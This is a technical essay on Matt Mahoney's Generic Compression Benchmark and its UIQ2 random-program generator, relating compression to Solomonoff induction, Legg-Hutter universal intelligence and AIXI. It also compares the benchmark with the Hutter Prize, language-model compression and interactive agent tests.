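# Matt Mahoney's Generic Compression Benchmark as a test of universal intelligence

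## Why compression might measure intelligence

Matt Mahoney, a data compression researcher and programmer, set up the Generic Compression Benchmark in December 2008 as a public ranking of compression programs. Each one has to compress the output of one million random programs, which a generator named UIQ2 produces, and the smaller the result, the higher the compressor ranks. According to the benchmark's page, *Generic Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney wants to find out how close compressors come to universal intelligence, an ideal that no computer can reach. The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as a mathematical measure of general ability.

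Mahoney's case for treating file sizes as evidence about intelligence goes through prediction.

### Prediction and code length

A compressor is a program that rewrites data in fewer bits and keeps enough information to restore the original exactly. Mahoney (2010) explains in *Data Compression Explained*, an online textbook, that every compressor contains a model and a coder. The model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. The coder turns those probabilities into bits, with short codes for likely symbols and long codes for unlikely ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that the best possible code for a symbol of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. For example, a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

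Take a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and suppose that 1,000 flips give 900 heads and 100 tails. The cost of recording them depends on what the model expects:

| Model's probability of heads | Cost of each head | Cost of each tail | Total for 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 469 bits |
| 0.5 (a fair coin) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1,000 bits |
| 0.1 (bias the wrong way round) | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits | 3,005 bits |

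The correct model halves the file, while the model with the bias reversed triples it, because it assigns low probabilities to the most common symbols and so gives them long codes.

A symbol can take 0.15 bits because the usual method, arithmetic coding, represents the whole file as a single number between 0 and 1 instead of coding each symbol separately. The coder starts with the full interval and narrows it at each symbol, in proportion to that symbol's probability. The final interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities, P, and a number that identifies it needs about log2(1/P) bits. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Mahoney describes a version that comes within one bit of the optimum for an entire string. The decompressor runs the same model on the symbols it has already recovered, gets the same probabilities and reverses the steps. Coding is thus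 a solved problem, and a strong compressor differs from a weak one mostly in how well its model predicts.

### Short programs and probable strings

Good prediction can require much more than counting frequencies. A model that gives every decimal digit of pi a probability of one tenth needs 3.32 bits per digit, or about 415,000 bytes for the first million digits. But Mahoney notes that some programs that print the digits of pi are only 52 bytes long, and such a program is itself a much smaller compressed form of the digits.

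The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. This length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a reference machine on which the programs run. Switching to a different machine changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator between the two. The translator's length is the same for every string, so the choice of machine matters less as strings get longer.

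Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 0.4% of strings can shrink by even one byte. Yet text, images, software and DNA do compress, which Mahoney calls "a rather remarkable fact" and takes as a sign that the data people care about generally have short descriptions.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned that preference for short descriptions into a probability distribution. Imagine a universal machine, one that can run any program, and fill its input tape with the results of fair coin flips. The Solomonoff probability of x, as Hutter (2003) defines it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is the probability that the machine's output starts with x. Any particular program of n bits turns up on the tape with probability 2^−n. Adding up the programs p that produce x gives

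M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p) ≥ 2^−K(x)

The inequality holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x), and the others can only add to it. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a million zeros. Then a million zeros have a probability of at least 2^−100, whereas a million fair coin flips would produce them with probability 2^−1,000,000. A patternless string of the same length gets no such help, since its shortest program is about as long as the string. (Strictly, M is not quite a probability distribution, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

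A compressor that uses M as its model encodes a string x in log2(1/M(x)) bits, which by the inequality is at most K(x), so the ideal predictor compresses at least as well as the shortest program. M also predicts well along the way. If a 500-bit program prints an endless sequence of bits, the sequence's total code length never exceeds 500 bits. Every bit in the sequence to which M gave a probability of one half or less uses at least one of those 500 bits of code, so there can be at most 500 such bits.

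The same reasoning covers data with real randomness. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the general bound. For any machine T that turns random bits into strings, M(x) is at least 2^−ℓ times the probability of x under T, where ℓ is the length of T's description. This means that a file compressed with M is at most ℓ bits longer than the same file compressed with T. If the correct model of the biased coin takes 50 bits to describe, M compresses the 1,000 flips to at most 519 bits, even though the bias isn't built into M. M is generic in the sense that it needs no tuning to a type of file, and on long enough data it compresses almost as well as a specialized model.

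No program can compute either K or M. Suppose a program could compute K. Then another program could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. That second program would need far fewer than 10,000 bits, yet it would output a string that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. M cannot be computed because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards its true value, but there is no general way to tell how far the estimate is from that value.

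Mahoney's practical example of the difficulty is a billion zero bytes encrypted with the password "foobar". That description fits in one line, but the file looks like random noise to a compressor that lacks the password.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Intelligence in the ordinary sense involves acting as well as predicting. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distills informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into a single one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. One example is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins turn out to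 be biased, a capable agent notices and changes its guess.

The measure adds up an agent's performance over all such environments:

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^−K(environment) × V(agent, environment)

V is the agent's expected total reward in one environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so that no single environment can outweigh the others with unlimited reward. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

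K(environment) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and 2^−K is the environment's weight. Some weighting is unavoidable because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30.

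IBM's chess computer Deep Blue rates very low on this scale because chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation would rate higher, since many environments, including simple ones, have some regularity it can exploit.

The choice of reference machine matters more here than it did for long strings. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines, but they have no proof. They say they offer a definition rather than a practical test, because K is uncomputable. They suggest that one way to approximate the definition is to generate programs at random, treat each as an environment and test the agent in a large sample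 of them.

### AIXI and the compression of experience

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given its actions. It weights each program by 2^−length, calculates the future reward that each course of action would bring under each program, and takes the action with the highest weighted total.

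In Mahoney's simpler description, AIXI guesses that the shortest program consistent with the past controls the environment. This is a fair summary, but AIXI actually uses all the consistent programs, so three 101-bit programs that agree with one another outweigh a single 100-bit program. Short programs still carry most of the weight, and finding the shortest program that reproduces a record is the same task as compressing that record as far as possible. Mahoney therefore describes AIXI as "our uncomputable compression problem applied to a transcript of past interaction".

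In the *Rationale*, Mahoney writes that Hutter proved optimal behaviour equivalent to compressing observations. Hutter's own position is weaker. He states that active systems, such as players of games, "cannot be reduced to induction systems", meaning systems that only predict, and gives an example with two environments. In one, a first action of 0 brings a reward at every later step and a first action of 1 brings none. In the other, the results are reversed. The agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in, so every agent without prior knowledge fails completely in one of the two. A pure predictor never faces this problem, because its guesses do not change what comes next. Hutter can prove that the average loss of a Solomonoff predictor approaches that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities, but no equally general guarantee exists for agents that act.

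So compression corresponds to the part of AIXI that learns what the world is like, and leaves out exploration and the choice of actions. On the benchmark's page, Mahoney describes compression as "a subset" of the problem of learning from rewards, which is closer to this view than the wording of the *Rationale* is.

AIXI, like K and M, is uncomputable. Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each at most time t per step. Its computing time is proportional to t × 2^l, so increasing l by one bit doubles the computing time.

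### Two arguments from compression to intelligence

Mahoney has argued for compression as a test of intelligence on two separate grounds, and they call for different test data.

The older argument concerns human language. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge, conversing by text with the machine and a person, cannot tell which is which. Mahoney argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that a perfect text compressor could pass this test. Such a compressor has a model that gives every string its true probability in human use. The probability that a person would give a certain answer to a question is then the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question alone. A machine that draws its replies from these probabilities would answer as people do.

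Compression is harder than passing the Turing test. A machine may fool the judge by always giving the most likely answer, even though real people's answers vary more, while a compressor's output gets longer when its probabilities are wrong. Experiments in which people guessed the next letter had put the information content of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character, for text containing only letters and spaces. Mahoney tested seven compressors of the day, and the best needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on a Thomas Hardy novel. When he scrambled the texts by swapping letters, words or phrases, the better compressors generally lost more, which suggests that they were using grammar and meaning. This argument for using text later led to the Large Text Compression Benchmark and the Hutter Prize, both of which use Wikipedia.

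None of this supports a test on random programs, because their output contains no grammar or facts about the world, and a compressor could compress it very well without being able to hold a conversation. The Generic Compression Benchmark depends entirely on the later argument from universal intelligence, which assumes that an agent may face any computable environment and that simple environments are the most probable. If that assumption also suits unknown data, a general compressor should do well on strings that random programs produce.

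This argument assumes that the Solomonoff distribution is the true prior for real data. Mahoney acknowledges that nobody has proved this, but argues from experience that simple theories tend to predict best, both in science and in machine learning. Legg and Hutter raised a more basic doubt about compression tests in their survey *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a year before the benchmark appeared. They were not sure that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose artificial intelligence. They were discussing text compression, but the doubt also applies to tests that use random programs.

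## The case for testing on the output of random programs

Most compression benchmarks use familiar kinds of file, and programmers write their compressors to suit them. At the end of 2009, paq8px led Maximum Compression, a benchmark with ten public files. Mahoney describes it as having specialized models for JPEG images, bitmap images, program code, text and structured binary data. A rival, WinRK, used a dictionary whose size the published totals did not include. Such programs are useful, but much of their advantage comes from what their programmers already knew about photographs, English and processors.

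Mahoney wants to test how well a compressor does on data from an unknown source. The choice of test data determines what kind of program can win. If strings come from some probability distribution, the model with the shortest average code is that distribution itself, just as the model that assigned heads a 90% probability did best on the biased coin. The ideal model for Wikipedia is therefore a model of Wikipedia, while the ideal model for strings from the Solomonoff distribution is the Solomonoff predictor. That predictor is not tuned to any type of file, so a test on such strings would reward generality directly. On the benchmark's page, *Generic Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney therefore predicts that programs designed for unknown sources will beat programs tuned to particular benchmarks or file types.

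The benchmark approximates the Solomonoff distribution because nobody can sample from it exactly. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents in environments made from random programs. Mahoney keeps the random programs but drops the actions and rewards, so a compressor only has to predict what the programs print.

### How UIQ2 makes a test file

Mahoney launched the benchmark on December 23, 2008 with a generator called UIQ v1, which he replaced with UIQ2 the next day. Every published score dates from the switch or later. A revision on December 30 only fixed a problem with compiling the source code.

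UIQ2 creates one million small Turing machines. For each of them it takes the following steps:

1. It fills a program of 128 instructions with random bits. An instruction is one byte, so the program has 1,024 bits.
2. It runs the program for at most 256 steps. The machine carries out the instructions in order unless one of them makes it jump, and some instructions add a bit to the output.
3. It packs the output bits into bytes, fills any space left in the last byte with zeros, and adds a byte of eight zeros to mark the end.

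About 63% of the machines run until they reach the limit of 256 steps. Another 29% stop because their next state would be state 0, which means halt, and 7% stop because they have just written a whole byte of zeros. Stopping there keeps zero bytes out of the strings, so a zero byte in the file always marks the end of a string. Each instruction outputs at most one bit, so 256 steps produce at most 256 bits, or 33 bytes with the closing zero. A machine that outputs nothing adds only the closing zero. The average is about 6.5 bytes, and the whole file is about 6.5 MB.

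A very small program shows how this works. The instruction 1100001x outputs the bit x: its seventh bit turns output on, and its eighth is the bit to output. Suppose that a program begins with these four instructions and that the other 124 output nothing:

| Instruction | Output so far |
|---|---|
| 11000011 | 1 |
| 11000010 | 10 |
| 11000011 | 101 |
| 11000011 | 1011 |

UIQ2 extends 1011 to the full byte 10110000 and adds 00000000, so this machine contributes two bytes to the file. A machine that printed 10110 would contribute the same two bytes, because zeros at the end of the output can't be told apart from the added zeros.

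UIQ2 keeps most of the preference for short programs that defines the Solomonoff distribution, even though every program has 128 instructions, because instructions that never run make no difference. If a machine's first two instructions form a loop, the other 126 can be anything. Any particular opening pair comes up once in 65,536 machines, or about 15 times per file. Behaviour that depends on ten particular instructions has a probability of 2^−80, so it will almost never appear unless many other programs produce the same output.

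Mahoney chose the details of the instruction set by experiment, varying the probabilities of different bits until the output contained both strings with obvious patterns and strings that compress poorly. For example, one instruction in eight is a conditional jump because higher proportions gave simpler strings, though he found that a proportion like one in 64 worked even better. The strong compressor ppmonstr reduces the resulting file to about 46% of its size.

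The instruction set is universal, so without the limits on time and program size it could express any computation. Two of its instructions can replace one instruction of a standard Turing machine, although output may take two more. The choice of instructions still matters, because the choice of reference machine has little effect only for long strings. The strings here average about 44 bits, and a translator between two instruction sets could easily be longer than that. Mahoney's experiments therefore helped determine what counts as simple in this test, and another universal instruction set might favour different compressors.

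### A public generator and a secret seed

Anyone can download UIQ2, but Mahoney does not publish the test files. UIQ2 gets its random bits from RC4, a cipher that expands a short key into a long stream of random-looking bytes. The key is a text called the seed, and UIQ2 discards the first 10,000 bytes of the stream. A given seed always produces the same file, and even similar seeds, such as "a" and "aa", produce different files. If the user does not supply a seed, UIQ2 picks 28 random capital letters, using small unpredictable variations in the processor's timing. There are more than 2^128 such seeds, far too many to try them all.

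Keeping the seed secret prevents a form of cheating that fixed public files allow. A programmer who has the test file can hide parts of it in the decompressor, which makes the compressed file smaller. The Calgary challenge, a contest on 14 files collected in 1987, counts the size of the decompressor for this reason. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* also counts it, because all entrants compress the same public extract from Wikipedia. With UIQ2, a programmer who does not know the seed cannot put the test file in the decompressor, so the decompressor's size does not have to count. Anyone can still check the results by generating a new file, which will give almost the same score.

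Anyone who knew the seed could replace all 6.5 MB with 28 letters and a copy of UIQ2, so the file's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny compared with the 3 MB that ppmonstr needs. To find that short description from the file alone, a compressor would have to break the cipher, much as it would with the encrypted zeros in Mahoney's earlier example. It can realistically exploit only the structure of individual strings and the fact that some strings are more common than others.

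The particular test file is hidden because its seed is secret, but the distribution it comes from is public. A programmer can run UIQ2 thousands of times, count which strings come up most often, and build a table of them into a compressor. The table carries no penalty because the decompressor's size is not counted. The best possible model for this test is UIQ2's own output distribution, so the test favours generality only to the extent that this distribution resembles the Solomonoff distribution. Mahoney concedes that he did not fully prevent tuning, and the top-ranked entry relies on a preprocessor made for UIQ2's strings.

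### Why the programs have a time limit

Programs that never stop make the Solomonoff distribution impossible to sample exactly, just as they make it impossible to compute. Any real generator has to cut off some programs before they finish.

Mahoney adds that hard-to-predict strings take too long to generate. He attributes the proof to Legg and states it using the busy beaver function BB(n), the largest number that an n-bit program can output. BB grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. According to Mahoney, any program needs at least about BB(n) steps to compute a string that requires an n-bit algorithm.

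This is false for ordinary finite strings, and UIQ2 provides a counterexample. A patternless 128-bit string requires a program of about 128 bits, but a program that lists the bits with the output instruction above prints the string in 128 steps.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a different result and does not mention busy beavers. Legg measured how hard an infinite sequence is to predict by the size of the smallest predictor that eventually gets every next symbol right. He showed that one small predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol some program produces within 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps those whose output matches the sequence so far, and predicts whatever the first of them in a fixed ordering prints next. Eventually the correct program is among those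 it runs, and every wrong program earlier in the ordering has failed to match the sequence and been discarded.

The proof also works with any other computable time limit in place of 2^n, which means that part of Mahoney's claim still holds. A predictor with a longer time limit needs extra bits only to describe that limit. So if no predictor of n bits can learn a sequence, any program that computes the sequence must repeatedly exceed every time limit that a somewhat shorter program can calculate. Sequences that only large predictors can learn are therefore, as Legg puts it, "practically impossible to compute", and a benchmark that leaves them out could not have used them anyway.

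But Legg also points out that limiting only the generator's time makes the problem trivial in principle, since his small predictor then learns to predict every sequence. He suggests limiting the predictor's resources as well and looking at how quickly it learns. The benchmark does both in practice, because compressors have to run on ordinary computers and their output is larger if they learn slowly. Even so, a theorem about what a predictor achieves eventually on an infinite sequence has little bearing on a million separate strings, none longer than 256 bits. A compressor sees too little of any one machine's output to learn much about that machine, so most of what it can learn over time is about the strings' common origin.

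### The cost of searching for the program

Mahoney argues that even with such short running times, a compressor could not feasibly find the program behind each string by brute force. He bases this on AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI. As he describes it, AIXItl tries all programs in order of length, running each for up to T steps, until one matches the data, and then predicts whatever that program prints next. Mahoney sets T at 256 and the program length L at 128 bits or more, so the search takes T × 2^L steps, or at least 2^136. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would need nearly 3 million billion years.

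AIXItl as Hutter defines it is more elaborate. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overstate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs the programs that meet its length and time limits, and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. The initial proof search usually takes far more computation than these runs.

Mahoney also calls AIXItl the optimal computable solution, which is too strong. Hutter's theorem compares it only with programs that meet the length and time limits and whose estimates have a short enough proof, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes stronger computable agents. Neither correction affects the argument about computing time, because Mahoney's simpler search also has to try up to 2^L programs.

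The value of L is a weaker point. It is easy to confuse with the length of UIQ2's programs, which is 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. L = 128 bits refers to the complexity that the programs can reach. Mahoney's proof is that for any string of 128 bits, a program of 128 output instructions prints it. There are 2^128 such strings and fewer than 2^128 programs shorter than 128 bits, so at least one of the strings has no shorter program. (Strings that contain a whole byte of zeros would stop the machine early, but excluding them lowers the figure only to about 127.9 bits.)

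This proves that UIQ2 can produce a string of that complexity, but doesn't show how often it does. Seven of the eight bits in each output instruction are fixed, so the probability that a random program consists entirely of these instructions is 2^−896. Other programs can print complex strings too, but ppmonstr compresses the strings to only about 24 bits each on average, including the closing zero byte. If the shortest program for a typical string is about as long, a search would take about 2^24 × 256 steps, or 4 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Brute force may well be feasible for a typical string, though it remains hopeless for the most complex strings in the file, to which Mahoney's figure of 2^136 applies.

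### Why scores are ratios

Each seed gives a different file, and some files contain more hard-to-compress strings. With a million random strings, Mahoney expects chance to change a result by about 0.1%. To reduce this error, he divides each compressor's output size by that of Dmitry Shkarin's ppmonstr on the same file. A score of 1 means that a program did as well as ppmonstr, and lower scores are better.

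Mahoney checked the method on ten files generated from the seeds "0" to "9". For each compressor, he calculated how much the output size and its ratio to ppmonstr's varied from file to file. The table gives some of his results, with the standard deviations as fractions of the mean.

| Compressor | Mean output (bytes) | Standard deviation of size | Mean ratio to ppmonstr | Standard deviation of ratio |
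|---|---|---|---|---|
| ppmonstr | 3,003,424 | 0.000303 | 1 | 0 |
| lpaq1 | 3,054,578 | 0.000352 | 1.0170 | 0.000120 |
| bzip2 | 3,682,430 | 0.000399 | 1.2261 | 0.000280 |
| zip | 3,941,988 | 0.000406 | 1.3125 | 0.000354 |
| No compression | 6,517,923 | 0.000645 | 2.1702 | 0.000582 |

For lpaq1, one of Mahoney's own compressors, the ratio cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds, from 0.000352 to 0.000120. A file that is unusually hard for lpaq1 tends to be hard for ppmonstr too, so the division cancels most of the shared difficulty. Weaker compressors benefit less. For zip, the standard deviation falls by only about an eighth, because zip misses many of the patterns that ppmonstr finds, which makes their results less correlated. Mahoney chose a strong compressor as the reference so that scores would be most precise near the top of the ranking.

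Across the ten files, lpaq1's ratios varied by less than 0.0005. If two strong compressors are run on different files and their scores differ by 0.0002, their order could therefore be due to chance, but the gap of almost 0.3 between lpaq1 and zip is too large to explain that way.

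## The case for other tests: human text, interactive environments and shortest programs

In 2006, two years before the generic test, Mahoney started the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has almost the opposite rules. Every program compresses the same public file, enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump. Marcus Hutter pays for progress on the same text through the Hutter Prize, which also began in 2006, using a tenth of the file, and moved to all of it in 2020. Both contests are based on the idea that a test of intelligence should use what people write. Other researchers object to compression tests on the grounds that intelligence has to include action, or that ordinary compressors never search for the program that generated their data.

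### What it takes to predict Wikipedia

Almost anything a reader knows can help predict the next word. The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates this with a Wikipedia passage on markup languages that has twelve words missing. Simple string matching could fill in "HTML and XML" before "documents", because the same phrase occurs earlier. Filling in "two" before "types of reference" requires noticing that the sentence goes on to list two. Guessing "attribute values" takes some knowledge of markup languages. Each such insight raises the probability assigned to the right word, so the word takes fewer bits to encode.

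Mahoney's *Rationale* gives the example of a speech recognizer that has to choose between "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach". The two sound nearly the same, so the recognizer has to estimate which is more probable in English. A compressor has to make the same estimate to give the more probable phrase the shorter code.

Text compressors can also be compared with people. Shannon estimated from guessing experiments that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. At the lower figure, according to the Hutter Prize, people might compress enwik9 to about 75 MB. There is no similar human standard for the output of random programs, and a person who predicted UIQ2's strings badly would hardly seem less intelligent for it. Mahoney considered general compression much harder than text compression. Some short programs print strings that no practical compressor can shorten,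 whereas we know text is predictable because people can predict it.

Programs can be tuned to a fixed public file, and Mahoney concedes that only secret data can prevent this. About a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links, XML tags and similar formatting, and a program can compress the file better by learning these formats without learning any English. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk about the contest, Fraser (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the winning programs learn meaning, grammar or just formatting, and suspects that some recent entries fit enwik9 too closely. The 2021 winner, starlit, sorts the articles to put related ones near each other, a trick that depends on the contents of this file.

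In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter accepts that the top programs may be somewhat tuned to enwik9, but expects major progress to come from programs that learn the rules of English from the text, not from thousands of hand-written rules. Hutter argues that programs that learn this way will compress other texts well too.

### Different defences against cheating

The three contests guard against hidden copies of the test data in different ways, and their hardware limits differ too.

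| | Generic Compression Benchmark | Large Text Compression Benchmark | Hutter Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | New file from a secret seed | enwik9, public | enwik9, public |
| Does the decompressor's size count? | No | Yes | Yes, and so does the compressor's |
| Hardware | Ordinary computers | Time and memory do not affect the ranking | One CPU core, no graphics processor (GPU), under 10 GB of memory, about 50 hours |
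| Result | Size relative to ppmonstr | Total bytes | Total bytes, with awards for gains of at least 1% |

The prize also counts the size of the compressor to discourage hand-made word lists, which then add two or three times their own size to an entrant's total. Its rules exclude secret test data because nobody could be sure that the data had not leaked. Another problem is that public text may already be in the training data of a network trained on the whole internet. UIQ2 largely avoids both problems because Mahoney can choose another seed if one leaks, and the new file will not be on the internet.

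### Large models and the cost of their weights

On March 25, 2026, nncp led Mahoney's text ranking with a total of 107,261,318 bytes. Fabrice Bellard built it around a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Tommy He (2026), in *tufazip*, describes a transformer entry that reached 105,388,353 bytes and took second place when it was submitted on September 7. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* that the entry needs about a week on two Nvidia B200 GPUs. By November 21, a dozen hybrid compressors, which combine neural networks with other methods, could beat the entry's score.

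The Hutter Prize allows far less computation, and its record size is larger. As of April 2026, the latest award listed in the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* went to Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024 for fx2-cmix, which needed 110,793,128 bytes. Another submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on fx2-cmix and adds a small network trained in advance, whose weights take up only 23,002 bytes.

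The tufazip result comes to 0.84 bits per byte, which is within Shannon's range for English. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Shannon's text had only letters and spaces. enwik9 also has capitals and punctuation, which make it harder to predict, and XML, which makes it easier.

By 2023 Mahoney thought the work on text was producing results, since the top compressors had come to use the same kind of network as large language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave more direct evidence. It compared how well about thirty public language models compressed text with their average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. The relation was nearly linear, with correlations of about −0.95 between bits per character and benchmark scores. But the models had broadly similar training, so a common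 cause, such as the amount of training, could explain much of the pattern.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues had already found in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the skill extends beyond text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the recordings to 30.3%. These results are good evidence against the complaint that learning from text produces only narrow ability.

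Those percentages leave out the size of the model, and Chinchilla would lose badly under the rules of either Wikipedia contest. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that the size rule excludes the systems in which AI now improves. If an extra terabyte of model saves 0.01 bits per byte, the saving offsets the added size only after about 800 TB of text. On enwik9, the same saving would offset only 1.25 MB of model. Since the whole file now compresses to about 105 MB, a model larger than that would lose even if it predicted every byte perfectly.

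Tommy He's program partly gets around the rule. Its network has 163 million weights, which would take 326 MB at two bytes each. The program stores only a smaller pretrained network of 4.33 MB, starts from this and keeps learning as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the same learning on the text it has recovered. This takes a lot of computation, and the network can still bring in very little knowledge from outside the file.

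The essay proposes dropping the size rule and having models predict future Wikipedia edits. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for what they added. Mahoney's generic test already has this plan's main advantage, because its test file does not exist until someone chooses a seed, and a decompressor of any size may enter. But its strings contain no facts, so a large model's knowledge of the world would help little.

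### Testing agents in random environments

File-size tests assume that good compression requires good prediction. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Pass (2026) proves that this holds for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, so that if one text comes before another, its compressed form does too. Arithmetic coding preserves order in this way. Any such compressor can be turned into a next-symbol predictor with nearly the same error, and vice versa. For compressors that don't preserve order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography assumes that they do exist.

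Even perfect prediction leaves out action, which is central to universal intelligence. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a test that includes action. They used randomly generated programs as environments, written in an extended version of BF, a deliberately tiny programming language. At every turn, the program read the agent's action and returned an observation and a reward. Short programs came up more often than long ones, and a limit on computation dealt with programs that got stuck. An agent's score was its average reward over a large sample of these environments.

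Legg and Veness tested an agent that acted at random, one that tracked which actions had brought the most reward, and several versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. They also tested MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. More sophisticated agents generally scored higher, and MC-AIXI scored highest. Ondřej Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* and got similar results for the simpler agents, but different ones for MC-AIXI. He also found the test sensitive to its settings and doubted that the environments were complex enough.

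Defenders of compression tests can cite MC-AIXI, an agent that learns how its environment behaves by context tree weighting, a data compression method, and then searches for the actions that its model predicts will earn reward. A better compressor could in principle give such an agent a better model. But CTW, a compressor that uses the same method, ranked only 96th in Mahoney's text ranking in March 2026, so an agent can apparently do well in interactive environments without outstanding compression.

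Compression is also much faster to measure. One pass over a 6.5 MB file is enough to compare two strong compressors to within a few hundredths of a percent, while an agent has to play for a long time in each of many environments.

### Which machine decides what is simple

Both kinds of random-program test depend on the machine that runs the programs. Bill Hibbard's *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) showed that a suitable choice of machine can make Legg and Hutter's measure favour any environment. For example, a universal machine could produce a game of chess from the one-bit program 0 and require every other program to begin with a 1 and thirty zeros. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together less than a billionth, so the measure would rank Deep Blue among the most intelligent agents.

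Legg and Veness's practical answer is to choose a simple machine. BF offers some protection against bias because its inventor wanted a language with a very small compiler and had no particular agents in mind, but its simplicity doesn't guarantee that the test is unbiased. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of machine can make even AIXI behave badly. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

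The objection applies to UIQ2's hand-tuned instruction set, but it is less serious for prediction than for action. The Solomonoff predictor loses at most the length of the source's description, a guarantee that agents that act don't have. If UIQ2 takes 2,000 bytes to describe on some other machine, an ideal predictor based on that machine would lose at most 2,000 bytes over the entire file, less than 0.1% of the 3 MB that ppmonstr needs.

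Real compressors are far from ideal, and the guarantee does not cover their ranking. Testing them on data from a second generator with a different instruction set would be a simple way to find out how much the ranking depends on Mahoney's choices.

### Asking for the program itself

Zip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and ppmonstr counts which symbols tend to follow which contexts. Neither searches for a program that could have produced the data. Hector Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, argues that popular compressors therefore detect statistical regularity but miss much of the algorithmic regularity that Kolmogorov complexity measures. For example, the digits of pi have algorithmic regularity, but counting how often each digit follows another doesn't reveal it.

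In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Ori Yoran, Kunhao Zheng, Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues (2025) test directly for algorithmic regularity. They give a language model a sequence, and it has to write the shortest program it can that prints the sequence exactly. Some sequences come from text, audio recordings and DNA, and others from random programs in a small language they designed. New problems are easy to generate, and running the program shows whether the answer is right.

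GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the natural and the random-program sequences. AI systems have since become so much better at programming that these results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

A drawback of the test is that a program fails if it gets one symbol wrong, whereas a compressor that guesses badly only uses a few extra bits. This matters most for noisy data. The shortest program for 1,000 flips of the biased coin would normally have to contain a decoder and several hundred bits of compressed flips. A model would have to work out those bits before it could write the program. The format also wouldn't suit UIQ2's strings, at least in an ordinary programming language. In Python, print() alone takes seven bytes, which is more than the average string in Mahoney's file.

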